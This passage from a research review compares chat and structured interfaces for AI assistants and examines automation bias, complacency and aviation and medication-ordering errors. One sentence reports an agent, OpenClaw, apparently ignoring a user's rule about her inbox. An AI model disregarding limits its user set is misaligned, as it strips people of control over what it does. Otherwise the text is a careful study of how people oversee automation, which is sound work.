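An assistant can also draw out missing details with questions, if users notice them. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google Research with people's own health concerns, in *Towards Better Health Conversations*. In one study, the assistant gave long answers with clarifying questions in the middle or at the end, and only one participant in ten answered the questions directly. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". The researchers later put the questions in the main column and the current answer in a column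 on the right.

In a further study, 130 people used both the resulting assistant and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. 90% of the standard model's first replies contained no questions. Participants found the questioning assistant more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. The model and the layout had both changed, so the study doesn't show which change led to the higher ratings. It also measured participants' opinions of the answers without checking whether the answers were correct.

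*Thinking Inside the Box*, by Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, tested a more structured version and appeared at the 2026 Graphics Interface conference. Twelve people used Gemini to build two small websites, an encyclopedia of fantasy creatures and a guide to alien planets. They typed free-form prompts for one site. For the other, they briefly described the project and then answered generated questions about where people would use the site, its tone, its main interactions, what should stand out and what to avoid. Each question had ready-made options and a box for extra detail. The tool then compiled the answers into a prompt.

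With the questions, participants typed about 24 fewer words when revising an unsatisfactory result. They also took almost 16 minutes longer, on tasks that the researchers had expected to last about 25 minutes. Their ratings of how well the site reflected their intentions differed by only 0.08 on a five-point scale. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the questions reduced the number of revisions, but they report only the number of words in the revisions, so the conclusion slightly overstates the result.

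Still, eight of the 12 participants preferred the questions, and ten said the questions made them think harder about what they wanted. One complained that the questions limited what the site could look like. With only 12 people from one university and no independent assessment of the websites, the experiment can't establish whether question-guided prompts produce better work. It does suggest that the questions lead people to put more effort into planning and less into revision, but add considerable time to such a small job.

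### Valid settings on the flight deck

Aviation provides the best-documented cases of people giving an automated system a valid instruction they didn't intend. On 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320, was approaching Strasbourg when it began to descend at about 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times the intended rate. It hit a mountain about a minute later, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

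The A320's crew used the same knob to set the descent angle in one mode and the vertical speed in another. The approach required an angle of about 3.3 degrees, which the control panel showed as "-3.3". In the vertical speed mode, "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. Entering a value meant for one mode while the system is in another is a mode error. It can lead to an automation surprise, in which the system does something its user didn't expect.

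The French commission of inquiry never established for certain that this happened. It thought the crew had probably commanded the steep descent unintentionally, by either confusing the modes or setting the wrong value. It considered a fault in the control panel less likely but couldn't rule it out. If the crew did confuse the modes, a mode label and a missing decimal point indicated the error throughout. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed with four digits.

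The second case involved a choice from a list. On 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757, was approaching Cali in Colombia. The crew had accepted a change of runway that left them little time, and they wanted to fly directly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart identified by the letter R. When someone typed "R" into the flight management computer, it listed beacons with that identifier. The first was Romeo, near Bogotá, more than 100 miles away. Rozo was not on the list because it was stored under its full name. The aircraft turned east towards Romeo. The crew noticed the problem and turned back, but the aircraft hit a mountain, killing 159 of the 163 people on board.

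Colombia's civil aviation authority concluded that one of the pilots had selected R, mistakenly believing it was Rozo. It was more confident about this than the French commission was about the descent mode, but it didn't treat it as the whole cause. The probable causes it listed included the crew's inadequate planning of the approach, their failure to abandon it, and their failure to return to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. It listed the mismatch between the names on the chart and in the computer as a contributing factor. The computer displayed a proposed route before a pilot confirmed it, so the crew could have caught the mistake, but they were short of time.

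The comparison with AI assistants is weak in several places. On the A320, a given mode and number always command the same descent. A workflow may pass the user's settings to a language model as text, and the model can misread or ignore them, as OpenClaw apparently did with Summer Yue's rule about her inbox. Filling in a form correctly therefore guarantees less than setting an autopilot correctly, unless ordinary software applies the form's settings. A language model could also do better than the autopilot by questioning a daily spending limit of €12. The finance officer has days to notice a mistake, while the crew near Strasbourg had about a minute. Accident reports cover flights that ended badly, so they can't show how often pilots choose the wrong setting and correct it a few seconds later.

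### Drug orders and defaults

Hospital software is closer to office work, because doctors fill in fields and somebody else carries out the order. *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005) examines a widely used ordering system at a large American teaching hospital. The researchers surveyed 261 junior doctors, held interviews and focus groups, and observed staff at work. They identified 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely.

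One arose because the ordering screen showed the units that the pharmacy stocked, and some doctors took these for the usual or minimum dose. If the pharmacy stocked a drug in 10-milligram tablets, a doctor might order 10 milligrams when patients normally needed 20 or 30. Doctors could also select the wrong patient from a list. The system's inflexible formats made some unusual orders hard to express, which is the trade fair problem in a more dangerous setting. The study mostly collected reports of error risks and didn't count how many patients received the wrong drug or came to harm.

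Defaults measurably affect orders. *Association of Lowering Default Pill Counts in Electronic Medical Record Systems With Postoperative Opioid Prescribing* (Chiu, Jean and colleagues, 2018) examined prescriptions before and after a health system reduced its default from 30 pills to 12. The median prescription fell from 30 pills to 20, and the share of prescriptions for exactly 12 pills rose from 2.1% to 24.6%. Doctors could enter any number before and after the change. Many evidently accepted the default, though the median of 20 shows that others still chose their own number.

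The default's influence was useful here because the hospitals wanted smaller prescriptions, but the same tendency causes trouble when the default is wrong for a particular patient. *Spotlight on Electronic Health Record Errors* (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, 2013) analysed 324 reports of errors involving default values. Most concerned when a patient should receive a drug, and the next largest group concerned the dose. Nearly all the reported events caused no harm. The reports were voluntary, so they can't show how common such errors are.

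A default that is usually sensible can also be wrong for a particular job. "Latest" is a good default for the policy version when the officer checks recent claims. If an auditor asks her to re-check claims from last November, the default applies rules that didn't exist then. She has to realise that she must change the version as well as the period, with no reminder in the version field.

### Errors that a form prevents

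Defenders of forms can argue that people notice the errors forms cause and forget the ones they stop. A required field prevents an omission, a menu prevents a misspelling, and a range check stops somebody from entering €1,200 as a daily limit when they meant €120. In *Effect of Computerized Physician Order Entry and a Team Intervention on Prevention of Serious Medication Errors*, Bates, Leape and colleagues (1998) evaluated a system at a Boston hospital that gave doctors menus of drugs, default doses and a range of possible doses. Serious medication errors that nobody intercepted fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days. Injuries from preventable errors fell by only 17%, which could have been chance. The study compared periods before and after the change, and the system replaced handwriting, so some of the gain came from more legible orders, an advantage forms wouldn't have over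 an assistant's chat box, where text is already typed.

Koppel's findings are compatible with this, because the same ordering system can eliminate illegible and incomplete orders while introducing mistakes with lists and defaults. Neither study measured the net effect on errors for an AI assistant. Simple checks also can't catch a valid value that is wrong for the job. A range check would accept the €100 default in the finance officer's form, although her department's limit is €120, and a menu that offers version 3 will accept it even when the job needs a different version.

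Checks that compare fields can catch some of these errors. The form could warn her that version 3 had expired before 1 April, the first day of the period she entered. Better still, the workflow could select the version by the date of each trip, so that nobody had to choose one and the late December claims got the right rules. But if her colleague got the changeover date wrong when he wrote that rule, every department using the workflow would repeat his mistake each month, whereas a careless sentence in a chat usually spoils one check.

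## Experiments comparing structured interfaces with open chat

Chats and forms let different mistakes into a request. To find out which interface leads to better work, researchers have to give people the same task and material, change the interface, and compare the results. A handful of studies have done this or something close to it. In two of them, people produced better work with more structure, though the gain was small in the larger study. None of the researchers planted the same mistakes in the assistant's output under both interfaces and counted how many of them people caught.

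### Splitting a request into steps

The earliest of these comparisons, *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022), predates ChatGPT. Language models then often did badly when one prompt contained several tasks, so the paper split the work into a chain of steps, each with its own prompt, and fed the output of each step into the next. Users could edit the output between steps. In the paper's example, a user wants to make blunt feedback on Alex's presentation friendlier and more useful. Given a single prompt, the model wrote a mostly impersonal paragraph without concrete suggestions for all three of Alex's problems. The chain first listed the problems, such as too many words on the slides, then proposed fixes for each, and finally wrote the paragraph.

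Twenty people completed tasks with both the chain and a single prompt, using the same underlying model. They got the better result from the chain about 82% of the time, and they rated it higher for transparency and control. They also ran individual steps separately to find the source of strange results. However, the study did not test a running conversation, and some of the gain probably came from asking a weak model to do less at once. Today's assistants can usually split up such tasks themselves, so the 82% figure is a poor guide to how much a chain would improve their results.

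ExploreLLM, the 2023 prototype that presented planning a trip to Tokyo as a set of cards, already had the model split the task into parts. Once a model can do that, visible steps mainly help the user, who can see which parts the task has and which are still empty.

### Preparing for a negotiation

By far the largest of these experiments tests that kind of visible structure. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) asked 800 online participants to prepare for a negotiation on behalf of Food Without Borders, a fictional aid organisation that wants to bring food to a refugee camp. Their counterpart was the Camp Commander, a militia member who controls access to the camp. Both sides want the food to arrive quickly. The organisation insists on choosing the recipients and giving nothing to the militia, while the Commander wants his guards to distribute the food and wants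 rations for militia members and their families. Participants had 15 minutes to work this out from 15 documents, some contradictory or incomplete, totalling almost 7,000 words.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four interfaces. One had only the documents and a notepad. Another added a chat assistant with access to all the documents. The other two added a scaffold to the chat, a visible set of headings that shows the parts of a task. The headings came from a field manual for humanitarian negotiators and covered what each side wants and why, where the sides agree and clash, and how a deal could work. In the prefilled version, AI had completed the whole scaffold in advance, with citations that opened the supporting document. In the built-up version, the scaffold started empty and the system filled it in from the participant's conversation with the assistant. Participants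 could apply or reject later changes, and the interface pointed out one area they hadn't yet discussed.

Both scaffolds therefore included the chat. The experiment compares chat alone with chat plus structure, whereas the finance officer is choosing between a chat and a form.

After the 15 minutes, participants lost access to the documents but kept their notes, chat history and sheet. They then had 17 minutes to answer ten written questions. For nine of the questions, two experienced negotiators had listed the points a good answer would contain. A participant's coverage is the average percentage of those points that their answers included.

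| | No AI | Chat | Prefilled scaffold | Built-up scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 181 | 260 | 206 | 153 |
| Share who completed the study | 48.3% | 54.6% | 45.1% | 44.9% |
| Overall coverage | 26.5 | 28.8 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Coverage of the deal's risks | 34.5 | 33.9 | 33.7 | 36.9 |
| Effort of preparing (1 to 7) | 6.39 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 6.17 |
| Felt agency (1 to 7) | 5.04 | 5.11 | 5.12 | 5.11 |
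| Felt ownership (1 to 7) | 5.91 | 5.52 | 5.23 | 5.10 |

People with any kind of AI covered 3.65 points more than people without it. The two scaffolds together added 2.36 points over chat (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 4.61). The standardised effect was small (g = 0.16, or about a sixth of the typical spread between participants). Even the best group covered only a third of the points.

The combined figure covers two scaffolds with different results. The prefilled sheet averaged only one point above chat (interval roughly −1.5 to 3.5), while the built-up sheet averaged more than four points above it (roughly 1.1 to 7.3). These intervals are calculated from the reported means and standard deviations. However, when Ma and colleagues compared the two scaffolds directly, the interval for the difference just included zero (−0.14 to 6.52), so the difference could be due to chance.

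The finance officer's workflow returns a finished table, so the prefilled sheet is the closer match to it. The experiment is therefore weaker support for workflows like hers than it would seem from the combined 2.36 points.

### What people asked for

The interfaces had a larger effect on what people asked the assistant to do. In the chat condition, 79% of those who used the assistant asked it to summarise or explain the documents. On average, nearly a third of each chat user's messages were passages from the documents sent without a question.

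With the built-up scaffold, 69% of users asked for help with strategy or a possible deal, compared with 41% in the chat and 35% with the prefilled sheet. Similarly, 58% asked for analysis of the Commander's position, compared with 23% in the chat and 19% with the prefilled sheet. Ma and colleagues distinguish four kinds of analysis: one's own side, the other side, how the two compare, and strategy. Users of the built-up scaffold tried an average of 2.4 kinds, compared with 1.2 in the chat and 1.0 with the prefilled sheet. They also sent more messages, but the gap remained when the researchers compared equal numbers of messages.

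The low figure for the prefilled sheet isn't necessarily a fault, since people who already have a finished analysis have less reason to request one. The built-up version also showed people what they hadn't yet discussed, which presumably explains some of the variety in their requests.

Among participants who used the same interface and sent a similar number of messages, each additional kind of analysis requested was associated with 2.66 more points of coverage in the answers. This link may not be causal, because keen participants may both ask for more and write more.

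Participants with more negotiating experience covered more points than novices when working without AI, but they didn't request a wider range of analysis in the chat. The researchers conclude that knowing how to do a job doesn't necessarily teach people how to delegate it to an AI. However, they didn't recruit professional negotiators, and almost half the sample had no formal negotiation experience, so the result may not apply to experts.

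People rarely asked the assistant to check, defend, correct or support a claim. Only 72 of 2,992 messages (2.4%) contained such a request, and they came from 52 of the 481 people who used the assistant. The share of users who asked at least once was 14% with the built-up scaffold, 10% in the chat and 8% with the prefilled sheet.

However, the 2.4% doesn't measure how often people checked, because it leaves out anyone who went back to the documents. The prefilled sheet made this easy, since clicking a citation opened the passage. Reading the source is also a better check than asking the assistant whether it was right.

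### Risks that the scaffold left out

The scaffold had a place for eight of the nine topics that the researchers scored. It left out the risks that could prevent the participant's proposed deal from working. All four groups covered those risks about equally, with no detectable difference.

Ma and colleagues relate this to the unprompted-item blind spot, in which people who use a decision aid attend to the considerations it names and overlook relevant ones it omits. They take the idea from Poh-Sun Seow's 2011 research on decision aids. The finance officer's form could cause this blind spot, since nothing in it would remind a less attentive colleague about the sales team's trade fair.

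The negotiation experiment is only weak evidence for this blind spot. People who used the scaffolds named about as many risks as people who used chat, and they should have named fewer if the scaffolds had drawn their attention away from risks. The scaffolds helped more than chat with the Commander's red lines, meaning the things he wouldn't concede (5.8 points), and with the main conflicts between the sides (7.9 points), but they showed no clear improvement on the other six topics they included. The missing heading may therefore not be why coverage of risks stayed flat. A direct test would include a heading for risks in only half the scaffolds.

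### Effort, agency and ownership

None of the AI interfaces made the preparation feel easier than working without AI. People with the prefilled sheet reported more effort than people with the built-up one. Ma and colleagues suspect this is because the finished analysis added reading to the case files, while the material in a conversation comes in smaller portions.

Ratings of agency were almost identical, with all four averages between 5.04 and 5.12. Participants rated whether they controlled the preparation, could decide which suggestions to use, and felt constrained by the system. Yet people with a notepad had no suggestions to refuse, while those with the built-up scaffold could steer the analysis and reject changes to it. The ratings may be similar because people judge their control against what an interface seems to offer.

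Participants' sense of ownership, the feeling that the preparation was their own work, was highest without AI, lower with the chat, and lowest with the scaffolds. Participants who built up the sheet felt no more ownership than those who received it complete. They had chosen what to pursue, but the AI had written most of the sheet.

### Dropouts and the AI grader

The analysis includes only 800 of the 1,712 people who entered the study. Of those assigned to the chat, 55% finished, compared with 45% of those assigned to a scaffold. If the scaffolds led weaker or less patient participants to quit, those who remained would score better even if the scaffolds had no effect on performance.

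As a rough calculation, suppose that everyone who would finish with a scaffold would also finish with the chat. Then roughly one in six of the people who finished with the chat would have dropped out with a scaffold. To explain the whole 2.36-point difference, these people would have to score about 13 points below the others in the chat group, which is a lot when the group's average is 29. But a gap of only one point would bring the bottom of the confidence interval to zero. The groups didn't differ detectably in age, education or the other characteristics the researchers recorded, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a difference in patience.

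A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the answers. The two negotiators had independently marked the answers of 100 participants, agreed closely on overall coverage, and resolved their differences to create a reference set. The researchers then tested the model on set-aside answers from 20 participants. It credited exactly the same points as the negotiators in 46% of the answers. On individual points, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed points and wrongly credited ones, was 0.82 out of 1.

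Random marking errors would affect all groups alike and largely cancel out over 800 people, but a bias toward certain wording might not. OpenAI models also wrote the sheets and the chat replies, and participants could paste text into their answers. If the grader gave higher marks for phrases typical of those models, it might have inflated the scores of people who had more of those phrases on screen, and 20 participants are too few to rule this out.

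The interfaces differed in other ways too. Both scaffolded versions highlighted relevant passages in the documents, but the chat-only version didn't. One model wrote the sheet and another answered in the chat. Everyone with the prefilled scaffold received the same sheet, so the result for that version depends on a single AI-written analysis.

Coverage counts the correct points in an answer but does not penalize false claims, a limitation that matters more for measuring how well users catch mistakes. A participant who included nine correct points and a false claim copied from the assistant would score the same as one who included the same nine points but noticed the false claim and removed it.

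### Failed code in a chat and in a workflow

Guo, Mohanty and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Interaction Modes and User Agency in Human-LLM Collaboration*, watched only nine people deal with errors. The participants did data work at a multinational company and analysed its internal data to answer questions such as whether one station in a plant contributes to anomalies at the next. Each person used a plain chat with GPT-4 for one task and a structured tool for another, in random order.

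In the chat, participants asked for code and ran it themselves. In the structured tool, they uploaded the data, described it, and entered their question along with any specialist knowledge the model might need. The tool offered three versions of a plan. After they chose one, the tool wrote, ran and repaired the code, then returned charts and conclusions.

When code failed in the chat, participants diagnosed the problem themselves and copied all or part of the error message back to the assistant. The structured tool handled most failures automatically, often without participants seeing them. When it couldn't fix a failure because it had reached the limit on how much text the model could process, participants could only reword their input and try again.

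This saved them work, but someone who sees only the finished chart can't tell whether the code ran the first time or crashed four times before it ran. Code that crashed repeatedly may deserve a closer look.

A crash also makes the problem obvious, unlike a silent error. Participants who debugged a crash in the chat might still have accepted an analysis that ran without crashing but answered the wrong question. Guo and colleagues describe what people did and said, but don't compare how many conclusions were right with each tool.

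Participants had doubts about both tools. One liked how quickly the chat answered but didn't know how to trust it "without actually redoing all the work myself". The structured tool let participants compare approaches before the work started, but some accepted the first suggestion without exploring the alternatives, and said they were short of time.

The study can't show whether the structure itself hid the failures, because the structured tool was also more automated. It planned and ran the analysis that chat users carried out themselves. A designer could keep the same fields and steps but have the workflow stop at every failed run and show the user what happened.

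### Chatbots and dashboards in manufacturing

Two studies by an Italian and British team compare a chatbot with a dashboard, a screen of charts and tables that users can filter and sort. The dashboards contained no AI, so neither study tests a structured AI workflow. They do show how getting an answer in conversation differs from finding it in the data, which is similar to the difference between the finance officer's chat reply and a table she can sort.

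*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 20 people, 18 of them with a computer science background. Each participant answered questions about a simulated factory, two using a GPT-4o chatbot and two using a commercial dashboard. An easy question was on which day in February the factory used the most energy. A harder one was which cutting machine would save the most money if it switched itself off when idle.

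Participants were clearly more accurate with the chatbot on only one of the four tasks, the question about the cutting machines. The researchers found no clear difference on the other three tasks, but with ten people per interface on each task, they could easily have missed one. Participants were also significantly faster with the chatbot on two tasks, including the question about the cutting machines.

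People's preferences depended on what they needed. When speed mattered, 15 would choose the chatbot and three would choose the dashboard. When they needed high confidence in the information, 18 would choose the dashboard, none would choose the chatbot, and two had no preference.

In the interviews, participants mostly explained this by whether they could check the answers. One said that seeing the raw data gave them more confidence. Some asked the chatbot the same question again to see whether the answer changed, and lost confidence when it did. Another wanted to know how the system retrieved its information before believing it. Repeating a question can expose a model that is guessing, but not one that misreads a column the same way every time. Some participants also used answers they doubted so they could finish the task.

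The larger study, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), involved 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries. Each used either a GPT-4o chatbot or a dashboard for three tasks of increasing difficulty. The table gives the researchers' estimated averages.

| Task | Accuracy: chatbot | Accuracy: dashboard | Time: chatbot | Time: dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
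| Easy | 93.3% | 85.7% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Medium | 86.6% | 82.7% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hard | 47.0% | 50.2% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Across all three tasks, neither interface had a detectable advantage in accuracy or time. The chatbot was faster on the easy task, and its lead in accuracy shrank by 10.9 points between the easy and the hard task. It's less clear whether the accuracy lead on the easy task was real, because the reported interval excludes zero but Figliè and colleagues write that no difference on a single task was significant.

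Managers found the chatbot less mentally demanding than the structured interface. The gap narrowed as the tasks became harder, but by the reported estimates it remained on the hardest task, where managers lost about half the available marks with either interface.

The lower effort didn't make people more willing to act on the chatbot's answers alone, but they were more willing to rely on the chatbot than on the dashboard if they could first verify the information with another analytical tool. The researchers recorded only stated intentions and didn't observe whether anyone would carry out the check.

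The accuracy score doesn't show whether a manager who answered wrongly had believed a chatbot's mistake or misread a correct response. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, which would probably do better on the hard task. Both studies always ran the tasks from easier to harder, so practice and fatigue may explain some of the differences between tasks. For the smaller study, Figliè and colleagues disclose that one of them holds a senior position at Zerynth, the company that supplied the dashboard. They also built the chatbot, so it's hard to say which way any bias would go.

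### What the studies measured

| Study | Comparison | Output quality | Effort | Felt control | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Chain or single prompt | Better with the chain about 82% of the time | More mental support with the chain | Higher with the chain | Not counted |
| Ma and colleagues | Chat with or without a scaffold | 2.36 points more coverage with a scaffold | No detectable difference | No detectable difference | Not counted |
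| Guo and colleagues | Chat or structured tool | Participants' opinions only | Participants' opinions only | Observed but not rated | Not counted |
| Figliè and colleagues (20 people) | Chatbot or dashboard | Chatbot clearly better on one task of four | Clearly lower with the chatbot on one task of four | Not rated | Not counted |
| Figliè and colleagues (134 managers) | Chatbot or dashboard | No detectable overall difference | Lower with the chatbot | Not rated | Not counted |

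The finance officer would need the last column. An evaluation of InkSync, a text editor covered later, comes closer to filling it.

### Better requests, better output or better checking

People might produce better work with a structured interface because they ask for the right things, because the model does better work, or because they check the result more effectively. If the whole benefit comes from better requests, a company could get much of it by giving its staff a good list of questions to answer before they start a chat, but it would still need another way to catch mistakes.

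The best-supported explanation is that structured interfaces help users make better requests. People with the built-up scaffold asked for a wider range of analysis, and those who did so covered more. In the study of data scientists, one participant used the field for specialist knowledge to clarify that a description the model might interpret as high values meant low ones. A chat user could have typed the same clarification, but the chat interface would not have prompted them for it.

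Participants with the prefilled scaffold received the AI's analysis without having to ask for it, and they scored only about one point above the chat group. This rough comparison suggests that requesting the analysis, or building the sheet, mattered more than having the finished sheet. The difference between the two scaffolds is uncertain, so this interpretation is also uncertain.

*AI Chains* provides the best evidence that structure improves the model's output, since the same model could do each part of the job separately. But users could also edit the results between steps, so some of the improvement may have come from people correcting the model. In the negotiation experiment, the researchers could estimate how much output quality mattered by grading the prefilled sheet. If the sheet scored 60 and the people using it scored 30, a better sheet wouldn't have been their main need. The medical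 experiment with 1,298 participants found a gap of this kind.

Most of the evidence that structured interfaces help users check output is self-reported. The industrial participants felt more confident when they could see the data, but nobody measured whether they caught more errors. The data scientists' experience suggests that a workflow can make checking harder if it hides signs of problems.

To isolate how well users check an assistant's output, an experiment would have to show everyone the same output, so that neither better requests nor better model performance could affect the result. For example, researchers could prepare verdicts on the 200 expense claims with ten planted mistakes, including the Swiss dinner bill that the assistant read as euros. Half the participants would request the check in a chat and half through a form. Within each half, some would receive the verdicts as a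 written reply and others as a table. The researchers would then count hits and false alarms for each group.

The main difficulty is that real chat users add their own instructions. If a participant mentioned the trade fair and the prepared verdicts didn't account for it, she would have good reason to distrust all 200, while a participant using a form would have no such warning. The researchers would need a task with no exceptions worth mentioning, which would also remove one of chat's main advantages.

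## Why people miss errors in automation they trust

Long before AI assistants, researchers planted faults in simulated cockpits and control rooms and counted how many people noticed. People missed many of the faults, sometimes even when the evidence was on the instruments in front of them. Human-factors researchers explain this mainly by complacency and automation bias, which are easy to confuse because both can lead people to miss errors.

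### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking reliable automation less often than its risk of failure warrants. Suppose the finance officer used to open 40 receipts a quarter, has found nothing wrong for a year, and now opens two. If two is too few for the risk, she is complacent, even if every verdict that quarter is right.

Automation bias means following an automated recommendation, or treating the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of judging the evidence oneself. Suppose she does open the receipt for claim 141, the Swiss dinner, and sees that the amount is in francs. If she lets the verdict stand because she assumes the workflow accounts for currencies, she shows automation bias even though she looked at the receipt.

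Automation bias leads to two types of error. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's recommendation although other evidence contradicts it, for example by refusing a good claim because the table shows "breach". In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The two ideas overlap in errors of omission, since someone who has stopped checking will also miss whatever the system doesn't flag.

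*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treats complacency and automation bias as different forms of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. It finds both in novices and experts, and concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

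In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators instead of solving them. Most of her examples come from process plants, and some come from flight decks.

The argument begins with designers who consider operators unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove them from the system. But designers make mistakes too, and they can automate only what they know how to automate. Operators get whatever tasks are left, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support.

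The work left to people is mostly to watch the automation and to take over, or call someone, when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only watched for years may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge of the process also fades, and people build it only by acting and seeing what happens. She reports a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

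When operators have to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who hasn't been controlling the process lacks this knowledge, a problem later researchers studied as loss of situation awareness.

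Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's last premise is that a company installs automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its work. She calls this an impossible task. If the computer uses more factors and works faster than a person can, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable. And if the company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, it isn't clear why the operator's judgement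 should override the computer's.

So automation leaves operators with a job that only someone in active control of the process could do. She adds that the most successful systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge also considers remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. The computer could make decisions using methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. She advises against raising the failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. She also wants automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. A language model's silent errors pose a similar problem.

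Experiments support Bainbridge's premises about skill and vigilance, but her premise about judgement rests on reasoning alone. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her idea of irony, a solution that makes a problem worse, from automation to training, procedures and design. These three are the usual remedies for inattentive operators, so the results of testing them matter.

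### Experiments with planted failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, present what they call the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel manually while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and the researchers measured how often people detected the routine's failures. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

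After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. The first group included people whose automation was consistently poor, so high reliability alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Perhaps people settle on a level of checking when nothing prompts them to change it.

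When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. This limits how far Bainbridge's point about vigilance applies, at least over periods of half an hour or so. The participants could watch the system well but watched it less when they had other work. The finance officer reviews her table between phone calls, so her situation is closer to that of the participants with three tasks.

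In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that monitored the state of the systems and recommended decisions. The other half had no aid and relied on the instruments.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that people with the aid had response rates far below those of volunteers who relied solely on the instruments. They made errors of omission, missing events that the aid didn't mention, and errors of commission, following its advice when the instruments contradicted it. The unaided group could respond correctly from the instruments alone, so missing information can't explain these errors. But most of the participants' decisions concerned single events on a simple display, whereas an officer without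 an assistant would have to work through 200 claims by hand and would make mistakes of her own by the hundredth.

In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested two-person crews and people working alone, under different instructions. Crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation didn't flag (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong directions (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced only the errors of commission. Training therefore helped, though it didn't prevent the problem, which qualifies the 2010 review's verdict. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but in the expense workflow that awareness may help more with the 23 claims marked as breaches than with the 171 that pass.

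A possible reason is that a recommendation gives people a chance to remember their training, which they don't get when the system makes no recommendation. The crew result is less relevant to the Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match, because people who work together can share an assumption that independent reviewers might not.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, asked whether bad experiences work better than warnings. In their simulation of process control, 24 participants used an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended how to deal with them. The researchers measured checking directly by recording which readings participants inspected before acting on a diagnosis, instead of inferring it from the faults participants missed.

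Participants generally checked too little to verify the aid's diagnoses. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more than those who hadn't, but still not always enough. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who checked least. Complacency therefore raises the risk of a commission error, though checking too little didn't always lead to a wrong decision. With 24 participants, the experiment can show that exposure to failures helps, but it gives little evidence of how much or for how long.

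### When it makes sense to check rarely

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, objected that researchers were too quick to blame the person monitoring the automation. People with several things to watch have to divide their attention, and a system that rarely fails needs only occasional checks. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss failures that occur while they are looking elsewhere, so a missed failure does not prove complacency.

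The finance officer's case shows how this works. She should check a passed claim if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the verdict is wrong, L is what the mistake would cost and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that 3% of passes are wrong, a check takes two minutes and always finds the mistake, and her time costs €40 an hour. Each check then costs €1.33, so it's worth making only if a mistake would cost more than about €44. If she follows this rule and pays claim 141, which is €6 over the limit, she has missed an error, but she hasn't been complacent.

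Checking is more valuable than the formula suggests, for two reasons. Finding the franc mistake once might let her correct a dozen claims, this quarter and in later ones. Checking also lets her estimate p. If she stops checking and a new version of the model starts misreading dates, she will go on using last year's 3%.

To test for complacency fairly, researchers need to record what people inspect and compare it with what a sensible person would inspect. This requires a known failure rate, a stated consequence for missing an error, and a checking task that takes a realistic amount of effort and time away from other work. Participants also need a way to learn the failure rate, or there is no reason to expect them to check as often as they should.

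None of the three classic experiments meets all of these conditions. Parasuraman and co-workers measured missed failures, but participants who had automation of constant reliability may have used the saved attention for steering. The Skitka experiment compared aided and unaided volunteers and showed that the aid made people worse at the task, which is a good reason to worry about the aid whether or not each person behaved sensibly. Bahner and her colleagues come closest because they recorded participants' checks directly. But they defined complacency as less than full verification, which assumes that full verification was worth the effort.

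The objection changes what a company should do about missed errors. If staff check too little for the risk, the company might train or remind them. If they already check about as often as makes sense, reminders will just take up their time, and the company needs to make checking easier or errors more obvious.

### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

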